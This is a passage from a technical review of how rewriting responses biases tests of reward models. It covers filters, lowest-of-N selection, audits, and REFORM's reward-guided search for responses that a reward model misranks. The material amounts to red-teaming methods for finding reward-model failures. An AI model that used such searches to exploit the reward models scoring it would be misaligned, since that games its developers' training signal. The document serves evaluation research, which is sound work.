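Another option is to rewrite both responses in a pair once with the same model, so that any gain in score they share cancels in the margin. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a benchmark in which Gemini 2.0 Flash removes a superficial feature from the chosen response and adds it to the rejected one.

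Matched controls seem to be rare in work on reward models themselves. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, used them to reduce a reward model's dependence on features such as length, emojis and sycophancy. Their method changes only the final layer, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of the model's internal state, r = w·h + b. For verbosity and for emojis and exclamation marks, they took the change in h that a rewrite caused and subtracted the change from a matched control rewrite. Because the reward is linear in h, this is equivalent to subtracting the control's reward:

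w·(h_test − h_control) = r_test − r_control

Liu and colleagues also trained a separate component to capture changes that different kinds of rewrite had in common, so that these would not be counted as length or sycophancy. On a benchmark in which the worse response has the more elaborate style, the full method raised the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 6.7 without this component. On all three of the study's benchmarks, removing the component reduced the gain for InternLM2-7B but increased it for a 3-billion-parameter model called GRM.

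## Filtering and selecting rewrites

A filter discards some of the generator's rewrites and leaves the scores of the rest unchanged, whereas double rewriting and neutral rewrites correct for the bias by comparing scores. Filters on meaning discard rewrites whose content no longer matches the original. They leave most of the generator bias in place, because correcting a typo or adding a bullet point doesn't change the meaning. Filters on score select rewrites by their reward, which can remove the bias but can also determine the test's result in advance.

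| Filter | What it removes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity threshold | Garbled or unrelated text | Polish, shifts in tone, small factual errors |
| Judge model | Changes that its instructions ask about | Everything else, including most polish |
| Human check | Changes that a careful reader notices | Polish, unless the checker has to look for it |
| Keep rewrites that lose reward | Every rewrite with a net gain | Low scorers, including damaged texts |
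| Keep the lowest of N | Some or all of the average gain | A bad case in place of a typical one |
| Match the original's reward | Any net change in reward | Nothing that a change in reward could reveal |

### Checking the meaning

The easiest check is a similarity threshold, like the one Wu and colleagues applied to some of their rewrites. It catches garbled text but can miss a change in tone, and it would have missed the one in the study by Revel and colleagues.

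A judge model can apply a more specific test, but only to what its instructions cover. Pathmanathan and Huang, studying reward-model failures, had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of altered responses from 1 to 5, and compared each rating with that of the original response. This would catch a harmless answer that had become harmful, but not a change in length or spelling, or a text that no longer answered the question. An aligned judge may also rate the generator's improvements as faithful because it would have made the same ones.

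People can check for more if they have a list of features to compare. A checker asked only whether two texts mean the same thing will probably approve a rewrite that corrects every typo. Asking separately about errors, tone, layout and level of detail would reveal such changes, though it takes longer.

A meaning filter that works can increase the measured gain. Suppose 90% of a generator's rewrites are faithful and gain 0.8 points, while the other 10% contain a mistake and lose 2 points. The average gain is 0.52, and removing the faulty rewrites raises it to 0.8. The higher figure correctly measures the effect of this generator's polish, but it also means the tester has more bias to correct.

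A strict filter can make a reward model look robust by leaving few real changes in the test, because near-copies of the original pass more easily than thorough rewordings. The filter may also remove more rewrites of one kind of response than of another. If the generator softens harmful responses, the rewrites that fail will mostly be of the harmful responses in a safety test, and the remaining pairs will be the milder ones. Reporting separate pass rates for chosen and rejected responses would reveal this imbalance.

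### Selecting on the reward

To compare the score filters, suppose that a generator's rewrites of one response produce normally distributed score gains with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Suppose also that all of the gain comes from polish and the reward model has no weakness for the test to find, so the correct result is zero.

A tester could keep only the rewrites that score below the original, but this filter produces an average loss for any reward model. About 16% of rewrites score lower, by 0.42 on average, so a sound reward model would appear to penalise rewording. If the generator had no bias, half of the rewrites would be kept and the average loss would be 0.64. The filter is a reasonable way to collect examples of failures, but it can't measure how common or how large they are.

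A tester could also keep only rewrites whose reward is close to the original's. This removes the generator's gain, but it also removes any reaction to the new wording. If a fragile reward model subtracted 0.8 from the reward for unfamiliar phrasing, the filter would keep the rewrites polished enough to offset that penalty, and the tester would again measure no change.

Matching on a second reward model avoids this circularity but corrects less of the bias. Suppose both reward models give rewrites the same average gain and the same spread, and their gains have a correlation of 0.5. Rewrites with no gain on the second model will still gain about 0.4 on the first, so matching removes only half of the bias. If the two reward models share a weakness, matching also hides part of it.

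### The lowest of several rewrites

A third method is to generate N rewrites of each text and keep the one with the lowest reward. For normally distributed gains with mean g and standard deviation s, the lowest of N has an average gain of

g − c·s

where c depends only on N. For four rewrites c is about 1.03, so with g and s both at 0.8 the average gain is −0.02, which is practically zero. The table compares this generator with an unbiased one that has the same spread. The last two columns give the chance that the selected rewrite of a chosen response reverses a margin of 1, meaning that it loses more than 1 point.

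| N | Average gain, biased generator | Average gain, unbiased generator | Reversals, biased | Reversals, unbiased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.45 | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| 4 | −0.02 | −0.82 | 4.8% | 36.0% |
| 8 | −0.34 | −1.14 | 9.4% | 59.1% |
| 16 | −0.61 | −1.41 | 17.9% | 83.2% |

Four is the right value of N only because the average gain happens to equal the standard deviation. With an unbiased generator, the same procedure would create a spurious loss of 0.82. A tester has to know g to choose N properly, and could then simply subtract g instead.

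Even when the lowest-scoring of four rewrites from the biased generator has the same average score as a single rewrite from the unbiased generator, the two have different distributions. The lowest of four reverses 4.8% of these rankings, while the single unbiased rewrite reverses 10.6%. Large losses are rarer with the lowest of four because its scores vary less (the standard deviation here is 0.56, compared with 0.8 for single rewrites). Individual texts also remain biased, since about half of the selected rewrites still score above their originals.

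Keeping or dropping rewrites according to their scores also changes what the test measures, a distortion called the selection effect. The result describes a bad case among four attempts instead of the reward model's typical behaviour. That can be useful, for example if someone will be searching for weaknesses, but the figure is meaningless without N, the number of rewrites the tester drew. In the table, the failure rate for the same reward model and generator ranges from 1.2% to 17.9% depending on N.

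The lowest-scoring rewrite may also deserve its score because it contains a real mistake. If 5% of rewrites contain a serious mistake that lowers the score by several points, the lowest of four will contain one about 19% of the time, and the lowest of sixteen about 56% of the time. The meaning filter therefore has to come before the selection, and whoever applies it should not see the rewards.

A tester who wants to cancel an upward bias selects the lowest-scoring of N rewrites for both the chosen and the rejected response. A tester who wants the worst case does the same for the chosen response but selects the highest-scoring rewrite of the rejected one. In this example, selecting the highest of four would raise the rejected response's score by 1.62 on average, and half of that increase is generator bias.

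Another option is to keep all the rewrites and report the spread of their scores. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing a language model's answers that accounts for disagreement, uses a language model to paraphrase each answer several times, scores every paraphrase and takes the standard deviation of the scores. A gain shared by all the paraphrases doesn't change the standard deviation, which would be 0.8 for both generators in the table. But the standard deviation doesn't show whether scores rose or fell, and it compares the paraphrases with each other, not with the original.

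The spread can also miss a bias in the answer itself. If an answer gains reward from a bulleted list and every paraphrase keeps the list, the scores will hardly vary. *DARC* acknowledges that paraphrases that preserve style may keep the feature a reward model overvalues, and adds rewrites aimed at such features. A mixture of the two kinds gave the best overall balance in its tests. When a rewrite fails its acceptance check, the method draws another, up to a maximum number of attempts, and then uses only those that have passed. Texts that are hard to paraphrase can therefore end up with fewer rewrites, which would lower N for those texts in a lowest-of-N test.

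### Steering a model towards failures

Picking the lowest-scoring of four finished rewrites is a weak form of search. REFORM, a method by Pathmanathan and Huang, searches more intensively by using the reward model at every token while a language model is writing. It deliberately selects on the score to find failures and train the reward model on them.

REFORM writes a new response to the same prompt rather than rewriting the existing one. To produce a new version of a chosen response, it starts with an aligned model, assuming that whatever this model writes will be acceptable. At each step it takes the aligned model's five most probable next tokens, adds each one to the text so far, and scores the five results with the reward model. It then favours tokens that lead to a low score, so the finished response should be good but still score badly.

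To generate rejected responses, Pathmanathan and Huang trained a second language model on the preference data with the labels swapped, so that the worse response in each pair counted as the better one. This model tends to write responses like the rejected ones, and REFORM steers it towards high reward.

The search scores unfinished text as a shortcut. Ideally it would estimate the reward of the complete response, but that would require finishing the text many times at each step.

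A term for fluency is supposed to keep the search from drifting into nonsense. For chosen responses, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, the first version of the paper, choose the token that minimises

r(x, text so far + token) + α · log p(token)

where p is the aligned model's probability and α a weight. This sign is wrong for the stated purpose. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so minimising the sum favours unlikely tokens. With α = 1 and equal rewards, a token with a probability of 0.01 (logarithm −4.6) would beat one with a probability of 0.5 (logarithm −0.7). A later preprint repeats the plus sign, but in a 2026 workshop version Pathmanathan and Huang print a minus, which favours likely tokens.

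The plus sign in the formula is almost certainly a misprint, because the code printed with the paper reverses the sign of the reward, converts the results into probabilities and adds the aligned model's own probabilities, which favors likely tokens. Even with the sign corrected, the formula doesn't match the code exactly. The code adds probabilities instead of logarithms, draws a token at random instead of taking the best one, and has no working equivalent of α, so a reimplementation based on the formula alone would run a different search.

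### What the search found

REFORM filters new responses by score alone, keeping only those that reverse the ranking of the original pair. It assumes that the models that wrote them kept good responses good and bad responses bad, although the researchers suggest adding human labels.

One printed example shows why that would help. The prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The chosen response suggests glitter or confetti and scores 3.2. The rejected one suggests dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins, which it warns could cause an allergic reaction, and scores 0.7. REFORM's response is a rambling refusal with several garbled words and scores −3.6. A refusal is less harmful than the rejected suggestion, so the low score is a failure by the paper's criterion. But a person who wanted an idea for a prank could reasonably rank the garbled refusal last.

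The workshop version adds a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 14B, for which the search found Chinese refusals to English questions. In one case the refusal scored −0.6 and the rejected response scored 1.2. Pathmanathan and Huang treat this as a multilingual weakness that a predefined list of attributes would have missed. The finding is a good reason to use the reward model to guide the search, though an English-speaking user could also reasonably mark down a refusal in Chinese.

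To repair a reward model, the researchers took the 5% of training pairs with the lowest training loss, and therefore the largest margins. They generated new versions of both responses in each pair and kept the versions that the model misranked. They then added these to the training data in the correct order and retrained the model from scratch. They did this on HH, the dataset of chatbot responses that Reber and colleagues also used, and on BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University.

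The published counts probably describe the data before filtering. The HH training set grows from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and BeaverTails from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are 10%, which is what two new pairs for each of the selected 5% would add if the filter removed nothing. But the researchers say the search often missed failures for rejected responses, so the filter would presumably have removed some pairs.

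When the reward models were trained from scratch, ranking accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each dataset has 512 test pairs, so the losses are about three and nine pairs. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs, accuracy dropped to about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

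In exchange, the retrained models were more robust to altered responses. Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement of 35% to 45%, although robustness to capitalised words fell slightly. They also used the retrained reward models in best-of-16 sampling and in two kinds of language-model training. The resulting answers were about as readable as before and, in Gemini's ratings, no more harmful.

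Many of the failures contain typos and stray capitals, so training on them teaches a reward model to overlook such flaws. The researchers argue that this won't lead a language model to produce them, because the training methods keep it close to the original model, which already writes cleanly. They think readability should come from the language model and not from the reward. A developer who uses the reward model to judge writing quality would have reason to disagree.

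### Why prompted rewrites missed the chosen side

In REFORM's comparison with two simpler methods, the simpler methods found failures among rejected responses but largely missed them among chosen ones. This asymmetry is the result that looks most like generator bias. Both simpler methods prompt a language model to rewrite the text. One asks for a random perturbation, and the other, taken from work on contrastive explanations, asks for a change in a named attribute. The researchers drew only one sample per test example, so picking the best of several attempts can't account for the difference.

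Pathmanathan and Huang's explanation is that failures depend on the particular reward model and a method has to use that model to find them. This explains why the guided search does better overall. It doesn't explain very well why unguided rewriting works on one side but not the other, since the failures on both sides come from the same reward model.

Generator bias would produce that difference. With the made-up generator from the lowest-of-N example and a margin of 1, a single rewrite reverses the ranking 40% of the time when it replaces the rejected response, but only 1.2% of the time when it replaces the chosen one. Without the bias, both figures would be 10.6%. A moderate upward shift in reward can therefore produce a strong asymmetry even when the reward model treats both responses alike.

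The instructions may have contributed too. In the attribute method, the generator had to make the rejected response better than the chosen one, or the chosen response worse than the rejected one. Improving a text is probably easier for an aligned model than spoiling it. If the generator followed the instructions, a reversed ranking could even be correct. But the random perturbation method showed the same pattern without any instruction to improve the text, so the attribute instructions can't be the whole explanation.

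REFORM had the opposite difficulty, covering chosen responses well but rejected ones less completely. It found more failures among rejected responses when allowed ten or more candidate tokens at each step instead of five, but the text became less readable. Its success with chosen responses shows that low-scoring versions of them exist, at least by the paper's criterion, even though the prompted generators didn't write them. The generators may have needed the reward model's guidance, or their output may have been too polished to score badly.

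Neutral rewrites from the same generators would help separate the two explanations. If subtracting the neutral rewrites' gain removed most of the asymmetry, generator bias would be the better explanation. Pathmanathan and Huang report no such control, and neither the later preprint nor the workshop version discusses generator bias.

### A test rewrite that lengthened the question

For the robustness tests, Pathmanathan and Huang had an ordinary aligned model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, alter the chosen responses in four ways. One made the text longer, and the other three changed the spelling, capitalisation or repetition of harmful words. They left the rejected responses unchanged and counted how many correct rankings the alterations overturned. In this design, an upward generator bias makes a reward model look more robust, so it can't have caused the failures they observed, although damaged rewrites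 could have.

The printed example of added length comes from a question about Muslim women wearing the burka. The chosen response, which leaves the decision to each woman, scores 4.6, and the rejected one scores 4.5. After Llama rewrites the chosen response, its score falls to −15.4. The rewrite begins by expanding the question ("if I may be so bold as to inquire") and continues in the same sentence for well over a hundred words. It mentions individual choice near the end but breaks off before properly answering the question, so wordiness alone may not explain the drop.

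This outcome is unsurprising because the researchers instructed Llama to lengthen "the text" without distinguishing the question from the answer. Other printed examples also contain an altered question followed by an altered answer, so their script probably passed both to Llama as a single text.

A text that mostly restates the question should get a lower reward than an answer. It is less clear whether the reward should drop by 20 points, but the original responses differed by only 0.1, so almost any drop would have reversed their ranking. The test counts the reversal as a failure of the reward model, even though much of the fault is in the rewrite.

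The retrained reward model's score is just as hard to interpret. It appears in a column labelled "Rejected Reward", probably a mislabelling of the REFORM model's reward. If so, retraining raised the score of the long rewrite from −15.4 to 4.5, above the model's 3.8 for the original answer. In the printed example of repeated words, the retrained model scores the original at 3.4 and the repetitive version at 8.8. Both results are successes in a count of overturned rankings, because the altered response still scores above the rejected one, but a reward model that scores damaged text above the original has arguably replaced one error with another.

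Neither the later preprint nor the workshop version describes a filter on these test rewrites. A similarity threshold might well have let the long rewrite through, since it stays on topic and uses many of the same words. Asking a judge whether the rewritten text still answered the original question would have been a better check. Two examples are too few to establish how many test items have such faults, so the 35% to 45% improvement may reflect both real gains in robustness and a greater tolerance for damaged text.

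## What published evaluations show about the size of the bias

The larger published evaluations don't include neutral rewrites, which would measure generator bias directly, so its size has to be estimated indirectly from tests designed to find weaknesses in reward models. In these tests, rewriting raised some scores and lowered others. The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from mathematics and is slightly negative.

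### How Reward Auditor works

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models by changing their inputs in ten ways. Five are small changes to the prompt, such as adding typos or a stray web link. The other five alter the responses by substituting synonyms, lengthening, restructuring with Markdown, translating, or translating with added detail and structure.

If M is the reward model's confidence in the chosen response before the change and M′ its confidence afterwards, the effect size is

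e = mean(M − M′) / standard deviation(M − M′)

A positive value means that confidence fell on average, and a negative value means that it rose. Dividing by the standard deviation makes reward models easier to compare, but readers can't convert the resulting effect sizes back into points of reward without the underlying data. For example, an average loss of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives the same effect size, 0.4, as an average loss of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

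To check that a loss isn't chance, Zang and colleagues use a paired permutation test. If a change had no systematic effect, the labels "before" and "after" would be arbitrary, and swapping them would make no difference. They therefore flip the sign of each pair's difference at random, recalculate the average loss relative to its standard error, and repeat this B times. If c of the shuffled results are at least as large as the real one, then

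p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

With 999 shuffles and c = 4, for example, p is 0.005. An ordinary t-test assumes the differences are roughly normal, but for most of the 26 models they were clearly not normal under several of the changes. A reward model fails only if p is below the significance level and e exceeds a tolerated margin.

### The same rewrites can raise or lower confidence

The second and third columns of this table show the published effect sizes averaged over the 26 reward models. The last three columns are for RM-Bench only.

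| Rewrite of the responses | Mean, RM-Bench Chat | Mean, RewardBench Chat | Models whose confidence rose | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | SOLAR-10.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lengthening | +0.03 | +0.39 | 13 of 26 | −0.38 | +0.77 |
| Restructuring | +0.10 | +0.44 | 6 of 26 | −0.49 | +0.91 |
| Synonyms | +0.24 | +0.17 | 2 of 26 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| Translation | +0.38 | +0.36 | 2 of 26 | +0.55 | +0.46 |
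| Translation with detail and structure | +0.15 | +0.48 | 5 of 26 | +0.17 | +0.70 |

Lengthening and restructuring the inputs made the Skywork model more confident, while synonyms and translation made it much less confident. The audit tests only for drops in confidence, so it counts lengthening and restructuring as harmless for this model.

The rises are too large to be due to chance. The accuracy changes in the paper's appendix are all multiples of 1/129, so the RM-Bench Chat subset probably has 129 pairs. Multiplying the effect size by the square root of 129 gives t-statistics of about −4.3 for lengthening and −5.6 for restructuring, both significant in a two-sided test. The accuracy changes would not be significant, because each amounts to only one pair.

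SOLAR-10.7B reacted in the opposite way to the same two rewrites, so a tester can't correct for a generator's habits by subtracting one fixed value. But SOLAR is a language model trained with DPO rather than an ordinary reward model, and its reward is calculated from the probability it assigns to the whole response. Every word contributes to that probability, so lengthening a response could change SOLAR's margins independently of polish. This can't be the full explanation, because another DPO model, tulu-2-dpo-13b, hardly reacted (+0.09 and +0.08).

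The starting texts seem to matter as much as the reward model. Synonyms and translation had similar average effects on both benchmarks, but lengthening had almost no effect on RM-Bench and did a lot of damage on RewardBench. *RM-Bench* (2024) focuses on subtle differences between responses. If the chosen responses in RewardBench were already fuller and better organised than the rejected ones, lengthening and restructuring both responses would remove that advantage and shrink the margin. Zang and colleagues instead suggest that RewardBench may contain more conversations that call for long or structured answers.

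The largest rises in confidence came on RM-Bench's Safety-refuse subset, where the right response is a refusal. Lengthening had an effect of −1.72 on ArmoRM and beyond −1 on three other reward models. The generator may have turned curt refusals into fuller, kinder ones that score better. But in reWordBench, paraphrasing did the most damage on safety items. The two results are compatible if rewriting raised the refusal's score more in RM-Bench and the harmful response's score more in reWordBench, but neither study measured this. On RM-Bench's mathematics and code subsets, the effect of lengthening stayed within 0.13 of zero. On the mathematics subset of RewardBench 2, however, it reached +0.40 for the same Skywork model that had gained confidence from lengthening on RM-Bench Chat.

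### Why these figures don't isolate the generator

Neither the description of the changes nor the appendix of examples names the generator. The lengthened answer in the appendix sounds like an aligned model's writing, since it includes the phrase "we can follow these steps" and ends by announcing the final answer. The paper's notation marks both responses as changed, so the generator presumably rewrote both.

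Let d be the effect of the requested change on a response's reward and b the effect of the generator's own habits, with w for the chosen response and l for the rejected one. The change in the margin is then

m′ − m = (d_w − d_l) + (b_w − b_l)

The audit measures the combined result after converting margins to confidence. Separating the two brackets would require a neutral rewrite of each response. Only the difference between b_w and b_l affects the margin, so a small effect size doesn't mean the generator bias is small.

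The rise of 0.38 for the Skywork model could have occurred because extra detail helps a correct answer more than an incorrect one, in which case the model was reacting to the requested change. Or the generator could have happened to improve the chosen responses more. The published figures fit both explanations.

In one printed example, a rewrite that was meant only to substitute synonyms also corrected a factual error. The original response calls flæskesteg, a pork dish, a "roast beef dish" made from pork belly, while the rewrite calls it a "classic Danish dish featuring roasted pork belly". If this was the rejected response and it was rejected because of the error, the reward model would be right to become less confident, but the audit would count the drop in confidence as a vulnerability. In the day-of-the-week example described earlier, lengthening introduced an error. Two examples can't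 establish how often the generator changed facts, but they show that it sometimes did.

### How often one rewritten response reverses a preference

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) altered one response at a time to find out which qualities drive a reward model's choices. They started from a pair of responses and called the one with the higher reward "chosen", whether or not people agreed.

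GPT-4o writes the rewrites from a prompt containing the question, both responses and their rewards. It first picks out the words in a response that relate to each of 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness or verbosity. It then rewrites the response once for each attribute, concentrating on those words. Its instructions are to make the higher-scored response worse than the other one, or the lower-scored response better.

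For comparison, they asked GPT-4o for 15 "random" perturbations of each response and generated another 15 with Polyjuice, an older rewriting tool built on GPT-2. They tested three small reward models on 150 pairs from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of pairs in which at least one of the 15 rewrites reversed the preference.

| Dataset | Generator and instruction | Higher-scored response rewritten | Lower-scored response rewritten |
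| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH, harmless | Polyjuice | 74% | 40% |
| | GPT-4o, random | 64% | 38% |
| | GPT-4o, by attribute | 76% | 85% |
| HH, helpful | Polyjuice | 97% | 14% |
| | GPT-4o, random | 84% | 23% |
| | GPT-4o, by attribute | 81% | 98% |
| HelpSteer2 | GPT-4o, random | 86% | 5% |
| | GPT-4o, by attribute | 83% | 39% |

The attribute rows can't measure generator bias, because the rewriting model was told to make the response better or worse. They show that improving a text can easily reverse the original preference. In about a quarter of the helpful pairs, all 15 improved versions of the lower-scored response scored above the other response. All 15 worsened versions of the higher-scored response scored below the other response in only about 1% of the pairs.

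With the instruction to concentrate on particular words, 74% of the helpful pairs had at least one rewrite on each side that left the preference unchanged, compared with 13% without it. The wording also changed more without the instruction, so the generator probably made more changes beyond the named attribute, although it may also have changed the attribute itself more strongly.

The random rewrites come closer to testing the generator's habits, and they contradict the idea that an aligned model always adds reward. If GPT-4o's rewrites tended to gain reward, they should have reversed more preferences when they replaced the lower-scored response than when they replaced the higher-scored one, but they reversed far fewer. Drawing 15 rewrites can't explain the gap, since each pair has the same margin in both directions. The random rewrites must have lost reward on average, or at least produced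 more large losses than large gains. Pathmanathan and Huang found the opposite asymmetry with prompted rewrites in their comparison with REFORM.

The losses have two likely causes, both in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a "random perturbation" without telling it to keep the meaning. On the harmless dataset, the rewrites had an average cosine distance of 0.70 from the originals (identical texts score 0), so many of them probably no longer answered the question. On HelpSteer2 the distance was only 0.18, but the prompt also forbids any characters other than English text and common punctuation, so responses with lists or bold text may have lost their formatting and, with it, some reward. Jiang and colleagues did not examine this.

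To isolate the effect of alignment, a study would keep the instruction fixed and replace an aligned generator with an unaligned one. Among these evaluations, the comparison of GPT-4o with Polyjuice comes closest. On the helpful dataset, GPT-4o reversed fewer preferences than Polyjuice when rewriting the higher-scored response (84% against 97%) and more when rewriting the lower-scored one (23% against 14%). This would be expected if GPT-4o's text scores higher than Polyjuice's. On the harmless dataset, only the rewrites of the higher-scored response fit this pattern. The instructions also differ, and Polyjuice is built on GPT-2, which produces much weaker writing than GPT-4o, so fluency alone could explain the gap.

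A rewrite can gain reward even when it is meant to make the response worse. In one pair, the higher-scored response avoided giving advice on dog-fight betting. GPT-4o made it less appropriate by adding disrespectful language, and the reward rose. Two stronger 8-billion-parameter reward models showed similar preferences for disrespectful versions. Jiang and colleagues reasonably treat this as a fault in the reward models. A neutral rewrite would have shown whether the rudeness or some other edit raised the reward.

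### Small changes in mathematics

The evidence so far concerns reversed preferences and changes in confidence. Research on process reward models reports the change in raw reward, which is easier to relate to generator bias. These models score each step of a solution, usually in mathematics, instead of the finished response.

An early version of *Reward Under Attack* introduced PRMProbe, a framework that applies eight kinds of change to worked solutions or their questions, and concluded that process reward models are generally robust to rephrasing and to changes in length. The fuller version, by Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), reports results for two models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites. The table gives the mean change in reward on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets.

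| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |

Averaging the results of the two length changes gives a rough estimate of the generator bias. If adding and removing words have equal and opposite effects on the reward, the average cancels the effect of length and leaves the effect common to both rewrites. The average is −0.01 for Qwen and −0.035 for Skywork, so GPT-4o's rewriting seems to have lowered these solutions' rewards slightly, though by far less than changing the numbers in the question did.

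Several features of the study could make the bias look smaller than it is. A correct solution that already scores close to 1 has little room to rise. GPT-4o also checked its own rewrites for equivalence, so it could have approved improvements that it tends to make. Tiwari and colleagues inspected a pair by hand if its reward had changed by more than 0.5, and removed the pair if they found a confounding factor. This could create a selection effect, because a flaw that shifted the reward by only 0.2 would not have triggered an inspection.

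That last problem is probably minor. To turn a true average gain of 0.02 into the −0.01 reported for Qwen, the researchers would have had to discard about 6% of all pairs, each with a gain of about 0.5. They don't report how many they discarded.

The paper is less consistent about changes that alter the meaning. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalised solutions paired with unrelated questions, while Qwen largely missed the mismatch. But their summary table shows a larger average penalty for Qwen (−0.32) than for Skywork (−0.20). The small figures for rephrasing do match the text, which puts the change below 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions.

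The average change is also not small for every kind of solution. Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model on the rewards from a smaller Skywork model, then rephrased its solutions to problems it had not trained on. Rephrasing lowered the average reward from 0.641 to 0.472. The average before training was 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain from training. The researchers attribute that share to style that the reward model happens to favour.

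Some of this drop could also come from the generator. If rephrasing causes a drop of 0.02 on any text, as it did for the larger Skywork model, the share due to style would be about 38%. Rephrasing the untrained model's solutions too would have provided a control. Still, the difference between drops of 0.02 and 0.169 fits the earlier argument that the effect of rewriting depends on the starting text. A solution already tuned to score well on a reward model can lose much of that advantage when another model rewords it.

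Rewording within a step is also a mild change. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five process-reward-style models on 4,687 reasoning chains, using changes that shouldn't affect a solution's correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and a DeepSeek model were most sensitive to extra steps, while Math-Shepherd and a Skywork model were most sensitive to position. A generator that splits one step into three could therefore shift the reward even if its wording has no effect.

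### Paraphrased instructions for robots

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, can act as reward models for robots by judging how far a robot has progressed towards a goal. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues built RoboRMBench to test whether these judgements depend on the wording of the goal. It has 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 verified paraphrases, or about nine for each recording. Some paraphrases change individual words, some change the sentence structure, and others restate the action or the goal.

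The robot's behaviour stays the same, so a better response can't explain any of the change in score. Paraphrasing the instruction still changed the progress scores substantially and sometimes turned a failure into a success, or the reverse. Unlike in a preference pair, there is no second score to cancel such a shift. The benchmark shows that these reward models are sensitive to wording. To find a generator bias, a tester would also need to know whether the paraphrases moved the scores in one direction on average, and whether paraphrases by people did the same.

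### Comparing the evidence

The table includes three studies from earlier sections. Most of the controls it lists served other purposes, so they give only partial information about generator bias.

| Study | Generator or type of rewrite | Texts rewritten | Control | What it supports about the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reber and colleagues, RATE | GPT-4o | Single responses, twice | The second rewrite | Rewriting shifts rewards even after the attribute returns to its starting value |
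| Wu and colleagues, reWordBench | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Prompt and both responses | None for the paraphrases | Paraphrasing does most damage on safety items, for unknown reasons |
| Pathmanathan and Huang, REFORM | Prompted language models | One response at a time | None | Reversals mainly among rejected responses, as an upward bias would produce |
| Zang and colleagues, Reward Auditor | Unnamed, probably an aligned model | Both responses | None | Rewriting can widen or narrow the margin, but the generator's share is unknown |
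| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o and Polyjuice | One response at a time | Random rewrites, with a different instruction | An aligned generator's rewrites can lose reward |
| Tiwari and colleagues | GPT-4o | Worked solutions | Opposite changes in length | An average loss of roughly 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, for mathematics only |
| Jeung and colleagues, RoboRMBench | Verified paraphrases | The robot's instruction | Identical robot behaviour | Wording alone can change a reward, but the average direction is unknown |
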